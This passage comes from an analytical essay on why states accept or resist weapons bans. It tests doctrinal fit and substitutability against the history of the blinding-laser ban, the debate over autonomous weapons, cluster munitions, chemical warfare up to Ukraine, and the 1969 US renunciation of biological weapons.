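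Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, asked more broadly why states accept legal limits on some weapons, including limits short of a ban. The article lists six criteria, which matches Scharre and Lamberth's count. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, counts seven, possibly because the article's discussion has a seventh heading, which covers exceptions and caveats.

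The two lists overlap only in part:

| Crootof's traits of a successful ban | Closest criterion in Watts |
|---|---|
| The weapon causes unnecessary suffering | Medical compatibility (whether ordinary military medicine can treat the wounds) |
| The weapon is inherently indiscriminate | None |
| The weapon is ineffective | Effectiveness |
| Other means exist for the same objective | Effectiveness, under the heading of access |
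| The ban is clear and narrow | None |
| Earlier rules covered the weapon or similar ones | None |
| The public and campaign groups are concerned | Notoriety |
| Enough states are committed | None |
| None | Novelty |
| None | Deployment (how widely forces have fielded the weapon) |
| None | Disruptiveness (whether it upsets the social or military order) |

Watts uses "access" to mean a weapon's ability to reach enemy forces or weaknesses that other weapons cannot. Incendiary weapons are an example. They inflict terrible burns, and by the early 1970s many states wanted to ban them. But burning liquid can reach soldiers in bunkers and trenches as few other weapons can. Gas can reach them too, but it is slower and more expensive, it lingers, and it may blow back on the attacker. In 1980 states restricted the use of incendiaries near civilians and left them legal against soldiers.

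A better version of a weapon can also make states less willing to give it up. In 1899 the major powers agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons or by similar new methods. When the ban came up for renewal in 1907, France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not ratify it. Crootof observes that states were far less willing to give up bombing from the air once they had airplanes.

The two scholars' agreement only modestly supports the two-factor hypothesis. Both drew their criteria from the same well-known bans that the criteria are supposed to explain. Crootof does not say how much weight each trait deserves, and Watts accepts that politics, culture, timing and even personalities can matter more than the weapon.

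Still, Crootof's list has one advantage for forecasting: it separates a weapon's effectiveness from the existence of other means to the same end. Chemical weapons have proved useful in many situations, yet the ban on them is one of the more effective weapons bans, perhaps because armies can do much the same job with high explosive.

### The ban on permanently blinding lasers

Blinding lasers are the clearest case of a weapon that probably would have worked but that states could easily do without. Sweden proposed a ban during the original negotiations on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Other states rejected the proposal. They disagreed about whether blinding by laser caused unnecessary suffering and feared that a ban might extend to other military lasers.

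The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) revived the issue of blinding lasers with expert meetings between 1989 and 1991. By 1995 the US Army reportedly had at least ten laser weapons in development, although Watts notes that they seem to have been meant mainly to target optical sensors. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* (2015) recounts the ICRC's warning that manufacturers were about to mass-produce and export blinding lasers that would cost no more than an ordinary rifle.

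In October 1995 states adopted Protocol IV, which bans the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. It does not cover other lasers that blind people as a side effect. By 2015 the protocol had 104 member states and no recorded violations, and Crootof thought it might be the most successful weapons ban ever.

Blinding lasers are meant to put enemy soldiers out of action, which rifles and machine guns already did. Wind and gravity hardly affect a laser beam, but it needs a clear line of sight, and Watts concludes that other weapons could reach every target a laser could. Crootof points to a closer substitute, the dazzler, a laser that blinds people temporarily. American forces in Iraq used dazzlers in 2006 on drivers who ignored warnings at checkpoints.

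Permanent blinding therefore offered little extra benefit. The equipment was cheap, so the main obstacle to adopting it was political opposition, which was strong. The ICRC campaigned with photographs of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, and the European Parliament called deliberate blinding abhorrent. This opposition outweighed the small benefit, so permanent blinding had a negative value over replacement, even for a rich army that had already paid for the research.

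Governments were much more protective of lasers that complemented their existing weapons. The United States would join the consensus only if the protocol did not restrict lasers for targeting, range-finding and countering optical devices. Japan wanted to exempt lasers used for guidance and measurement. Giving up these lasers would have been a significant military loss, because a dazzler can't guide a bomb. The resulting law lets soldiers use a laser to kill an enemy but not to blind one, a distinction Crootof calls "morally bizarre" but explainable.

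The case does not fit the formula perfectly. The effects of dazzling wear off, and some studies expected permanent blinding to devastate morale. The Iraqi checkpoints also came eleven years after the ban, so they do not show what the negotiators thought they had available in 1995. The argument is safer if it rests on rifles, which every army had.

Proliferation offers a rival explanation. Experts at the ICRC's 1991 meeting expected advanced countries to have blinding lasers to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. Human Rights Watch argues that this prospect helped persuade armed forces that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon than if everybody did. The formula doesn't account for this, because it compares one force's options without including the effect of its enemies buying the same thing.

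### Whether the laser ban is a precedent for autonomous weapons

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic told the story of the laser ban to support a similar ban on fully autonomous weapons. They argued that the same five concerns apply to both:

- **Public conscience:** Under the Martens Clause, a treaty provision dating from 1899, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience protect people where no specific rule does.
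- **Civilians:** Both weapons could do them serious harm.
- **Proliferation:** Both could spread to repressive governments and armed groups.
- **Legal clarity:** States disagreed about whether existing law already prohibited blinding lasers, and the protocol settled the question.
- **Legitimate technology:** The protocol did not hold back laser-guided weapons or laser eye surgery. A ban on autonomous weapons need not affect self-driving cars or remotely piloted drones.

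Human Rights Watch acknowledged that blinding lasers were one type of weapon and "would not have been a groundbreaking addition to warfare", whereas autonomous weapons are a broad class that could revolutionize it. It considered a ban on autonomous weapons more urgent for that reason.

Crootof replied in November 2015 that these differences make the laser ban a poor precedent. States gave up blinding lasers because they understood what they were losing and had other ways to get it. Autonomous weapons can operate where a person could not survive or react fast enough. Armed forces already had some in service, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether a given system was choosing its own targets. A list combining both scholars' criteria had twelve conditions for a successful ban, and Crootof found that only one, public campaigning, clearly favored a ban on autonomous weapons.

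Part of this dispute is about what counts as an autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch meant future weapons that would act without meaningful human control, and said that none existed yet. Crootof counted any system that can independently select and engage targets, including some missiles and sea mines already in use. States would give up less under a ban on the narrower category, at least until they build such weapons. The two sides were also answering different questions, because the revolutionary potential that may be a good reason to want a ban is also a reason to expect states to resist one.

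Human Rights Watch called for formal negotiations to start in December 2016 and produce a new protocol within one or two years. States did not adopt one in that time, as Crootof would have predicted, but this is weak evidence about substitutability because the convention works by consensus, so a few opponents can block what most members want. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, also expected resistance, but mainly because states were still unsure how effective the weapons would be. Trabucco, a legal scholar at the University of Copenhagen, describes AI weapons as "too diffuse to ban outright".

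Measuring substitutability by mission makes the disagreement more manageable. A human sentry can do much of the work of an autonomous sentry gun, but no human can replace a system that has to shoot down an incoming missile within seconds. If substitutability matters, states should be more willing to limit sentry guns than missile defenses.

### When a substitute disappears

The hardest problem for the concept is that a substitute available in peacetime may be gone when a force needs it, for example because of a shortage. An April 2026 article in War on the Rocks describes forces firing $1.5 million stealth cruise missiles "because no alternative exists" and using $3 million Patriot interceptors against far cheaper Shahed attack drones. In peacetime, an analyst might rate the Patriot an adequate substitute for a cheap interceptor because it can destroy a Shahed, but it stops being adequate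 when the drones arrive faster than factories can build Patriots.

Enemy countermeasures can have the same effect. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (2026) describes China's efforts to keep American forces, especially aircraft carriers, far from its mainland. If those efforts succeed, carrier aircraft will no longer be a good substitute for long-range missiles in a war near China. Similarly, jamming can disable remotely piloted drones, so armed forces that use them may want drones that need no radio link.

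The formula can allow for this by using the expected benefit of the alternative. Suppose the well-equipped navy from the earlier example has a 70 percent chance of keeping its missiles and aircraft available throughout a war, and will otherwise have to rely on patrol boats worth 10 points. The alternative is then worth 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 10 = 38 points, and the value of the sea drone rises from 2 points to 14. But the drone is vulnerable too, and an analyst who discounts only the old weapons will be biased toward new ones. If the navy expects enemy defenses to cut the drone's benefit from 60 points to 45, the drone's value falls to −1.

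Cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, have gone through this kind of reassessment. By Watts's account, one munition can cover as much ground as dozens of ordinary shells or bombs. Ordinary ammunition is therefore a workable substitute only for a force that has plenty of it. In July 2023 the United States agreed to send cluster shells to Ukraine, and President Biden cited the shortage of ordinary artillery ammunition as a reason.

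A different enemy can change whether existing weapons are adequate, even without a shortage. Lithuania's withdrawal from the treaty banning cluster munitions took effect in March 2025. The Lieber Institute's *Cluster Munitions and Anti-Personnel Land Mines* (2025) reports that Lithuania cited the Russian threat and its need for operational flexibility. American policy had shifted earlier. War on the Rocks' *Cluster Munitions and Rearming for Great Power Competition* opposed bringing back types that two administrations had judged unnecessary, but took seriously the argument that a change in likely adversaries justified reconsidering them.

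These reversals could make the hypothesis impossible to refute, because someone can always explain a surprising adoption by claiming that the substitutes had run out. To prevent that, a forecaster has to specify the opponent, the length of the war and the stocks on hand before rating the alternatives. A 2021 forecast for Ukraine, for example, might have rated ordinary shells an adequate substitute for cluster shells in a three-month war but a poor one in a two-year war.

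## Chemical weapons and the dispute over why most armies gave them up

The main European armies used hardly any poison gas in the Second World War, and the United States and Russia later destroyed their declared stocks. On receiving the Nobel Prize in 1919, the German chemist Fritz Haber had predicted that no military would "be able to ignore poison gas" in a future war. His prediction was reasonable at the time, because gas had caused about 1.29 million casualties in the First World War, according to Mattox (2020) in *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons*.

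Scholars have argued that most armies gave up chemical weapons because of moral revulsion, fear of retaliation in kind, or gas's lack of military value. The historian Bret Devereaux argues for the last explanation in an essay in the *Collections* series on the military history blog ACOUP. His argument relies on both doctrinal fit and substitutability. The essay covers only lethal chemicals, and its exclusion of tear gas matters a great deal in Ukraine.

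### Biddle's modern system

Devereaux borrows a distinction from Stephen Biddle's book *Military Power* (2004). By the First World War, artillery and machine guns had become so powerful that massed troops in the open could not survive them. Armies responded with methods that Biddle calls the modern system. Defenders rely on cover, concealment and dispersal, and they move once firing has revealed their position. Attackers use fire to pin the enemy in place and then go around.

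Small units have to adapt to the ground in front of them, so sergeants and junior officers make many decisions themselves. Fighting this way requires long training, many vehicles and radios, and a government that trusts its junior officers, which rulers who fear a coup often do not.

Devereaux uses the term more broadly than Biddle and includes doctrines of rapid attack such as AirLand Battle, which aim to advance faster than a defender can organize a response. Armies that cannot fight this way fall back on trenches and sieges, and Devereaux calls them static-system armies. The two kinds of army differ more in training and doctrine than in equipment. Iraq had plenty of tanks in 1991, but by Devereaux's figures it had more than 25,000 dead, compared with 292 for the American-led coalition. The coalition's control of the air probably explains part of that gap.

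### Devereaux's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- **Protection against gas is cheap.** Devereaux takes this point from Meselson. A modern gas mask and protective suit together cost roughly $500, less than a rifle, while no armor a soldier can carry will stop a one-ton bomb.
- **Contamination slows an army that depends on movement.** If a gas attack breaks the enemy's line, the attacker still has to cross the contaminated ground.
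- **High explosive does the job as well or better.** It is also cheaper and easier to store, and using it costs a state less diplomatic goodwill.
- **An army that uses the modern system therefore gains nothing from gas.** A similar opponent will have masks and sealed vehicles. A static army is already so vulnerable to precision munitions and rapid movement that gas would add nothing.

Under the two-factor hypothesis, gas fits military doctrine poorly because of contamination, and high explosive is its substitute. Devereaux calls the comparison between the two "a value-against-replacement question", which is the same idea as value over replacement.

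Devereaux's evidence comes from states that had every reason to use whatever worked. Stalin did not use gas when German troops were close to Moscow, and moral scruples are unlikely to have stopped him. Israel seems to have developed chemical weapons but never found a battlefield use for them, even in wars that threatened its existence. The United States and the Soviet Union spent much of the Cold War looking for a role for gas, and both ended up reducing its role.

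Each case has another possible explanation. Stalin may have expected Germany to retaliate with gas against Soviet troops, who had worse protection. The Cold War record is more persuasive because both superpowers had gas and kept studying it, but they also had nuclear weapons. Soviet planners seem to have seen gas partly as a stopgap for when tactical nuclear weapons ran out. In that role, the substitute for gas was a nuclear weapon rather than high explosive.

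### The cost of fighting in a mask

Scharre and Lamberth point out that gas can be useful even if it kills nobody. The threat of it forces enemy soldiers to fight in protective gear, which makes it harder to breathe, see and shoot accurately. They argue that far more states would use chemical weapons if military value were the only consideration.

A commenter on Devereaux's essay also objected to the price. The commenter argued that protective gear only gives soldiers time to leave a contaminated area, that they have to replace it within a day, and that the army has to clean or destroy contaminated radios and vehicles. If so, $500 buys a soldier one day of protection.

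Cheap protection therefore prevents most deaths but not disruption. Disruption helps an attacker only if the enemy suffers more of it, and an army that wants to exploit a breakthrough has to send its own troops through the same ground in the same masks. A defender trying to delay an attack would gain more, but another reader, who had served for years in chemical defense, thought minefields could do that better. Despite this objection, Devereaux's conclusion holds for armies that plan to win by movement, although it now depends mostly on the premise about contamination.

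### Gas as a weapon against cities

Between the world wars, many people's main fear about gas was that bombers would drop it on cities. A city cannot disperse or hide, and bomber crews never have to cross the ground they contaminate, so neither the modern system nor the premise about movement applies to this use of gas.

The remaining explanations are protection and high explosive. Britain distributed gas masks to civilians, which Devereaux takes as proof that a rich state can protect its people. This explanation is only partly convincing, because civilians would probably have found masks harder to live with than trained soldiers did. High explosive and incendiaries are the better explanation, since the RAF preferred both to gas. The political scientists Price and Tannenwald note in *Norms and Deterrence* that the firestorms in Tokyo in 1945 caused more destruction than the atomic bombs did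 a few months later.

They also think the public's fear was out of proportion to the danger. After the First World War, chemical manufacturers in the United States and Britain exaggerated what gas could do because they wanted protective tariffs, and the armies' gas departments did the same because they wanted to survive. The campaign backfired by encouraging governments to ban gas.

Price and Tannenwald then ask why fear of retaliation should have prevented the use of gas when it did not prevent firebombing. They answer that diplomats had already set gas apart as a threshold that states should not cross. Another possible explanation is substitutability. If gas added little to what bombers could already do, even a modest risk of retaliation was reason enough not to use it. The bombing of cities in the Second World War is consistent with both explanations.

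### High explosive against troops under cover

The claim that high explosive works at least as well as gas is probably true of the First World War as a whole. According to Mattox, about 93 percent of gas casualties survived. Gas also failed to break the trench stalemate, while tanks and new infantry tactics eventually succeeded.

However, a weapon may still be effective even if most of its casualties survive. Colonel Harry Gilchrist, who wrote the US Army's official comparison of casualties in 1928, argued that wounding an enemy soldier was strategically more valuable than killing one. He estimated that each wounded soldier took up the time of four or five other people.

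High explosive also worked poorly against soldiers in deep shelter, a weakness that Devereaux's essay itself describes, so it was an incomplete substitute for gas. Biddle found that some First World War bombardments approached nuclear weapons in total explosive force but still failed to blast infantry out of their trenches. Erich von Falkenhayn, who led the German General Staff, wrote afterwards that ordinary weapons had "often failed completely" against trenches, and that Germany turned to gas for this reason.

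American commanders faced a similar problem in 1945, when Japanese soldiers were defending Pacific islands from caves and tunnels. On May 29, General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, raised the possibility of using gas against the last pockets of resistance, according to a memorandum by John McCloy, the assistant secretary of war. Marshall hoped to reduce American casualties. He considered gas no less humane than phosphorus or flamethrowers and thought the government could deal with public opinion. But President Roosevelt had publicly promised in 1943 that the United States would not use gas first, and that was still the policy when Japan surrendered in August.

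Price and Tannenwald treat the American decision not to use gas against Japan as important evidence of a taboo. They argue that the United States faced no threat of retaliation and that gas would have been "enormously effective" against troops in caves. Marshall's interest in gas supports the second point. He led one of the best-equipped armies in the world and still thought gas might do something that its other weapons could do only with the loss of many American lives.

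Others in Washington were less impressed with gas, and the General Staff's study of it was lukewarm. American troops also had flamethrowers, which could reach into caves but were very dangerous to use. The 1945 debate therefore undermines the claim that a modern army gains nothing from gas, but does not settle how much it would have gained. It is also an incomplete test of the taboo, because the war ended before an invasion of Japan could have made Roosevelt's promise harder to keep.

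### Iraq and Syria

If gas is useless mainly to armies that fight by movement, armies stuck in static wars should find it more attractive. Devereaux argues that this happened in the two largest cases of chemical warfare since 1945.

Iraq invaded Iran in 1980 and turned to gas after its attempt at a war of movement failed. It used gas first to stop Iran's mass infantry assaults and later to clear the way for its own attacks. Some Iranian units reportedly did not have enough rifles for all their soldiers, so they were unlikely to have enough masks or the training to put them on quickly. Iraq could buy modern weapons, but its army could not use them well enough to make gas unnecessary.

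In Syria's civil war, Bashar al-Assad's government fought through long sieges, and its chemical attacks fell mostly on civilians. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the global ban, concluded that the Syrian air force attacked the town of Kafr Zeita with chlorine in October 2016, injuring dozens of civilians. The government had few modern guided weapons, and Devereaux compares gas with what its forces did have, which was often barrels filled with explosives and scrap metal. Because the best alternative was poor and the victims had no protection, gas had a higher value over replacement than it would have had for a better-equipped force.

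The retaliation explanation fits Syria about as well. Scharre and Lamberth write that Assad used gas against his own people without fear of retribution. Devereaux also allows that politics played a part, since Assad was already so isolated that further outrage may have done him little harm. A government that depended more on foreign support might have decided differently.

The best evidence that Iraq's army was static in Devereaux's sense is its collapse in 1991, three years after the war with Iran ended. Calling an army static only after it has used gas or lost badly is the same error of hindsight that can distort judgments of doctrinal fit.

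### The chemical taboo

Price and Tannenwald use "taboo" to mean a prohibition that imposes penalties and also affects how states understand their own interests. Their main evidence is a list of wars in which a state did not use gas even though it could have done so without facing retaliation in kind. Besides the war against Japan, they name the Spanish Civil War, the Korean War, France's wars in Indochina and Algeria, the Vietnam War and the Soviet war in Afghanistan.

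Devereaux's argument can account for several of these cases, since American and French forces had far more conventional firepower than their opponents. Afghanistan is a doubtful example, because Devereaux thinks Soviet forces may have used gas there against civilians. Spain is the hardest case for the static-war explanation, because both sides were poorly equipped by great-power standards and fought long sieges, so on Devereaux's account they should have been tempted to use gas. A static war alone does not seem to be enough to make an army use it.

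Price and Tannenwald also reject the idea that states banned gas because it was useless. They point out that military staffs have often judged it useful and that experts have never agreed it has no advantages. They argue that the ban owes a great deal to chance. In 1899 delegates at The Hague prohibited shells designed to spread asphyxiating gas before anyone had developed one, mostly because they thought the promise would matter little. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban on first use, although a subcommittee of experts had unanimously recommended restricting gas only as states might restrict other weapons, by forbidding attacks on cities. The resulting treaty never took effect, but it became the model for the Geneva Protocol of 1925.

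Devereaux's view that states readily give up weapons they do not value is consistent with what happened in 1899. It fits the 1920s less well, because by then armies had used gas on a huge scale and the experts wanted to keep it.

The deepest disagreement is about why armies were so unprepared to use gas. The two-factor hypothesis implies that officers neglected gas because it suited their plans badly. Price and Tannenwald argue that legal and moral stigma helped to keep gas out of ordinary military planning, and that armies might well have assimilated it otherwise. If they are right, poor doctrinal fit is partly a result of the taboo, and an analyst who finds no gas in an army's manuals cannot assume it was left out because it was not useful.

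The record of the British and German armies supports both sides. Their officers objected to gas mostly on practical or cultural grounds, and rarely on legal ones. But an ambitious officer has little reason to champion a weapon that politicians might never allow anyone to use, and armies rarely solve the practical problems of weapons that nobody champions.

The taboo has clearly affected what governments are willing to say. In 1915 Germany defended gas as no crueler than shells. Iraq made no such argument in the 1980s and did not admit to using gas until the last year of the war, when it claimed to support the general ban but said it was defending its own territory. In July 1988 its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told critics, "You are living on a civilized continent."

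Aziz was drawing on an old double standard. Winston Churchill wrote in 1919 that he strongly favored using gas against "uncivilised tribes", as Mattox recounts, and Italy justified its use of gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36 by denying that Ethiopia was a civilized nation. The taboo was weakest when the attacker considered the victims inferior. These victims usually also had neither masks nor the means to retaliate, so all three explanations predict much the same victims.

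### Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is a better test, because Devereaux wrote the essay before it began. The front has often been static, both armies have modern equipment, and Ukraine says it does not use chemical weapons.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, allows police to use tear gas but prohibits soldiers from using it as a method of warfare. Scharre and Lamberth call this perverse. Tear gas is one of several riot-control agents, chemicals meant to irritate people temporarily. Most of the evidence from Ukraine concerns a tear gas called CS.

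#### What investigators found

In May 2024 the OPCW described the two sides' accusations against each other as "insufficiently substantiated", according to Kyiv Independent's *Watchdog*. Ukraine then asked for technical help, and OPCW teams made three visits. OPCW (2024) covers an incident near the village of Illinka on September 20, 2024, and OPCW (2025) covers one near Mariivka on February 28, 2025. Independent laboratories found CS gas in samples from all three visits. The OPCW did not determine who was responsible, as Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* notes of the report on the second visit.

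Dutch and German intelligence services went further in July 2025, concluding that Russian use of tear gas had become standard practice, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russia further intensifies its use of chemical weapons in Ukraine* (2025). They also confirmed an earlier American accusation that Russia was using chloropicrin, a more dangerous choking agent that dates from the First World War. Peter Reesink, the head of Dutch military intelligence, said that Russian officials had taught soldiers how to use these chemicals and that this was more than "ad-hoc tinkering at the frontline". Reuters, which reported his remarks in *Russian use of chemical weapons against Ukraine 'widespread', Dutch defence minister says* (2025), could not independently verify that either side had used banned chemicals.

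In November 2026 Ukraine sent OPCW members its own investigation of the September 2024 incident. The investigation was the first to link the tear gas to Russian forces, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026), and its evidence included a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel. The OPCW said Ukraine's handling of evidence met its standards, but Russia's envoy called the Telegram post a fabrication (Vivdych, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, 2026).

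Russia denies using illegal munitions and accuses Ukraine of doing so. The Russian state media report *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Украиной конвенции о запрещении химоружия* (Aleshin, 2026) dates two alleged Ukrainian chloropicrin attacks to January 6 and April 17, 2026. Ukraine rejects these accusations.

#### The scale of use

Estimates of the scale come from Ukraine, which has an interest in a high figure. Chemistry World reported the foreign ministry's count for February 2023 to October 2024. The Dutch Ministry of Defence cited a later Ukrainian total, and Ukraine's Permanent Representation to the OPCW gave another in *Addressing the threat from chemical weapons use* (2026). The most recent total appears in Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026). Each monthly rate below is the average increase per month between one total and the next.

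| Date of count | Cases, at least | New cases per month since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 4,600 | |
| July 2025 | 9,000 | about 550 |
| March 2026 | 12,500 | about 420 |
| November 2026 | 14,000 | about 180 |

The apparent slowdown in 2026 may be real, or it may come from rounding and delays in compiling cases. The totals also include both tear gas and more dangerous chemicals.

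By July 2025 Ukraine had attributed at least three deaths directly to chemical exposure, and Reuters reported that more than 2,500 people injured on the battlefield had described symptoms of it. The Dutch Ministry of Defence believes that many more soldiers died indirectly, when the chemicals forced them out of cover and conventional weapons killed them.

#### Which explanation the war favors

The timing supports the explanation based on doctrine and substitutability. The Permanent Representation of Ukraine to the OPCW says that chemical weapons use was not widespread in 2022, when Russia was attempting a quick victory, and that it grew after the attempt failed. If this is accurate, one army changed its behavior as its way of fighting changed, which is more informative than a comparison between two countries. But Russia also introduced a new tear gas grenade at the end of 2023, so better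 supply explains some of the growth, and Ukraine may have become better at recording cases.

Russia's method also shows a flaw in comparing gas and high explosive ton for ton. Russian troops have reportedly used the two together. In that role, gas complements conventional weapons by making them more effective against soldiers in shelters, so high explosive cannot fully substitute for it. American troops used tear gas for a similar purpose in Vietnam.

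Devereaux's essay is easier to defend on lethal gas. It excludes tear gas, and nobody has shown that Russia has used nerve agents on the battlefield in Ukraine. But Devereaux also cited Russia among the powers that had dismantled their chemical arsenals because they expected never to need them, and saw no sign that Russia was preparing for battlefield use. Dutch and German intelligence findings contradicted this in 2025, describing support from Russia's military leadership, large investments and the recruitment of new scientists. If Russian soldiers now expect to use tear gas and their commanders plan for it, the Russian army has assimilated it.

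The taboo did not prevent these attacks, although it may have limited them. Russia still denies them, and most of the confirmed cases involve tear gas, which police forces use every day. Russia has also suffered diplomatically. In November 2025 it failed for the third time in a row to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, according to Kohanets, in *Ukraine Elected to OPCW Executive Council for 2026–2028*. A year later, 34 countries and the European Union called on it to stop. But the invasion had already brought sanctions and isolation, so using tear gas probably did Russia little further harm, much as it was for Assad.

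Ukraine has no known chemical arsenal, so Russia has little reason to fear retaliation in kind. That could explain why it has felt free to use gas, but not why it has relied mostly on tear gas. Russia may see little military benefit in deadlier agents, or it may fear how Ukraine's allies would respond. The stigma could also be stronger for nerve agents than for tear gas. The public evidence is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

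Ukraine's conduct is further evidence that a static front is not enough to make an army use chemical weapons. If its denials are true, two armies facing many of the same tactical problems on the same front made opposite choices. Ukraine depends on weapons and money from governments that condemn chemical warfare, so it could lose far more than Russia by using tear gas.

### Which premises survive

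The premise about contamination is the strongest, but it applies only to armies that need to cross the ground they have attacked. Cheap protection makes gas a poor way to kill trained soldiers, but gas can still slow them down or drive them into the open. The premise about high explosive holds for open battle and for bombing cities, but not against troops in caves, trenches and shelters.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Devereaux's. An army that expects to win by movement has little reason to prepare for lethal gas warfare against a well-equipped enemy, but it may find chemicals useful if its advance stalls and the enemy digs in. To forecast this, an analyst would have to judge how likely a war is to become static, whether the enemy has masks, what other weapons can reach troops under cover, and how much the army's government has left to lose diplomatically. The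 analyst can assess all of these before anyone uses gas. An analyst who had looked only at Russian doctrine in 2021, with its plans for a war of movement, would probably have missed what happened after 2022.

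## Biological weapons: American renunciation and Soviet expansion

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States in November 1969. At about the same time, the Soviet leadership decided to build a much larger biological weapons program. Both countries had large nuclear arsenals and poison gas, so if substitutability had decided the matter, they should have made the same choice.

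Much more evidence is available on the American decision than on the Soviet one. Most of the American papers are public, but Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that all the Soviet documents from the time remain classified. The officers who ran the program, he reports, have spoken only to deny that it existed or that it was offensive. Outsiders have learned about the program mainly from civilian scientists, some of whom defected.

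### The American review of 1969

Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird asked for a review in April 1969 because he expected criticism of the chemical and biological programs to grow (Wampler, 2001, *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*). The review's main report, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), put the biological program's annual cost at $36.4 million, about a fifth of the sum proposed for chemical warfare. The biological program was already shrinking, as the Defense Department had cut its research funding from a peak of $39 million in 1964 to about $30 million.

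Several objections concerned doctrinal fit. Disease takes time to incubate, so it is of little use to a commander who needs quick results, and it is a slow way to retaliate. At the November 18 meeting where Nixon heard the arguments, his science adviser, Lee DuBridge, estimated that incubation might take two weeks and retaliation another two. He also warned that nobody knew how far an epidemic would spread. Mauroni (2014) reprints the minutes in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*.

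These doubts were about the military usefulness of biological weapons, not their ability to kill. Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the American armed services), had told an earlier meeting that they would be highly effective against civilians. But the staff of the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy, concluded in a summary that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility".

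The Joint Chiefs did have one battlefield use in mind. Before landing on an island, American forces might spread a disease that made most people ill for a week or so without killing them. But according to the staff summary, such weapons would help only if the United States used them first, against an unprepared enemy with no means of escalating. The review also noted that most countries would consider such use illegal.

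Other objections concerned substitutes. The National Security Council's minutes of the October 30 discussion, *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), show Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, asking why the United States would need biological weapons in a war in which it was already using nuclear ones. Vannoy replied that it would depend on how much destruction the country wanted. He added that a strict nuclear arms control agreement might leave the United States with nothing to match a Soviet biological arsenal. That was a reasonable warning that a substitute can disappear, but no such agreement existed, and every agency except the Joint Chiefs thought nuclear weapons were a sufficient deterrent.

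Historians have also suggested that the United States renounced biological weapons to avoid showing weaker states a cheap weapon. *Biological warfare*, a book review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, finds it plausible that American planners worried about hostile poor countries acquiring a "poor man's atomic bomb". On this account, Nixon's renunciation was meant to mislead such countries into thinking that biological weapons were not worth the effort, although secret American trials had shown how many people they could kill.

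The 1969 papers support this only indirectly. Everyone at the October meeting agreed that a country could acquire biological weapons before nuclear ones, and the main report noted that a limited capability need not be expensive. But neither the report's list of arguments against keeping the weapons nor Kissinger's memorandum to Nixon mentions the danger of imitation. Both papers were top secret, so there was no obvious reason to leave it out.

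Domestic politics is better documented. Nixon told the November meeting that public relations were very important, and Laird complained that people who opposed biological warfare also opposed chemical warfare, which he considered necessary for deterrence. Renouncing biological weapons may have looked like a way to protect the chemical weapons program.

| Reason for giving up biological weapons | Factor |
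|---|---|
| They act too slowly for most battles and for prompt retaliation | Doctrinal fit |
| Their effects are hard to predict or confine | Doctrinal fit |
| Nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack | Substitutability |
| They would add little in an all-out nuclear war | Substitutability |
| Weaker states might copy a cheap weapon | Neither |
| Renunciation would answer critics and help arms control | Neither |
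| Separating the two programs might protect chemical weapons | Neither |

### Why Nixon kept chemical weapons

The same review is a useful check because it also covered whether nuclear weapons made nerve gas unnecessary. Some officials argued that they did, and Kissinger thought it inconceivable that the United States would rely on gas if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe. Yet Nixon kept a chemical arsenal for retaliation and gave up only its first use.

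Redundancy with nuclear weapons therefore cannot explain the biological decision by itself, since the United States kept its chemical weapons despite much the same argument. Fit with military doctrine explains the difference fairly well, because gas acts quickly and a chemical reply would force the enemy to fight in masks and protective suits too. American intelligence also had evidence of Soviet exercises with chemical weapons but none of exercises with biological ones, so the case for matching the Soviet Union was stronger for gas.

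The Joint Chiefs' resistance was also weaker than their formal position suggested. General Earle Wheeler, their chairman, first defended the biological stockpile as cheap insurance. The agents and delivery systems cost $7 million a year, and the production plant could start work in 30 days, but reopening it after a closure would take two to three years. Later in the same meeting, Wheeler said that the Chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones and would like a minimal defensive research program.

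Earlier that year, in *Why Not Poison?*, the biologist Matthew Meselson had advised supporters of arms control to address professional soldiers as well as civilian leaders. Meselson also gave Kissinger, a former Harvard colleague, studies of the weapons' risks and limited usefulness. The officers never endorsed renunciation, but they cared too little about the program to fight hard for it.

In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had kept a small quantity of biological agents and toxins in violation of Nixon's order. The CIA had been stockpiling such agents for assassinations, for which nuclear missiles are no substitute. It could therefore reach a different conclusion about biological weapons than the armed forces did.

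### The Biological Weapons Convention

In 1969 Britain, which had already given up its own biological weapons, proposed a treaty to ban them. Earlier negotiations had covered chemical and biological weapons together, and the Soviet Union opposed separating them until 1971, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The United States and the Soviet Union then negotiated the final text. The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and possession of biological weapons but permits defensive research.

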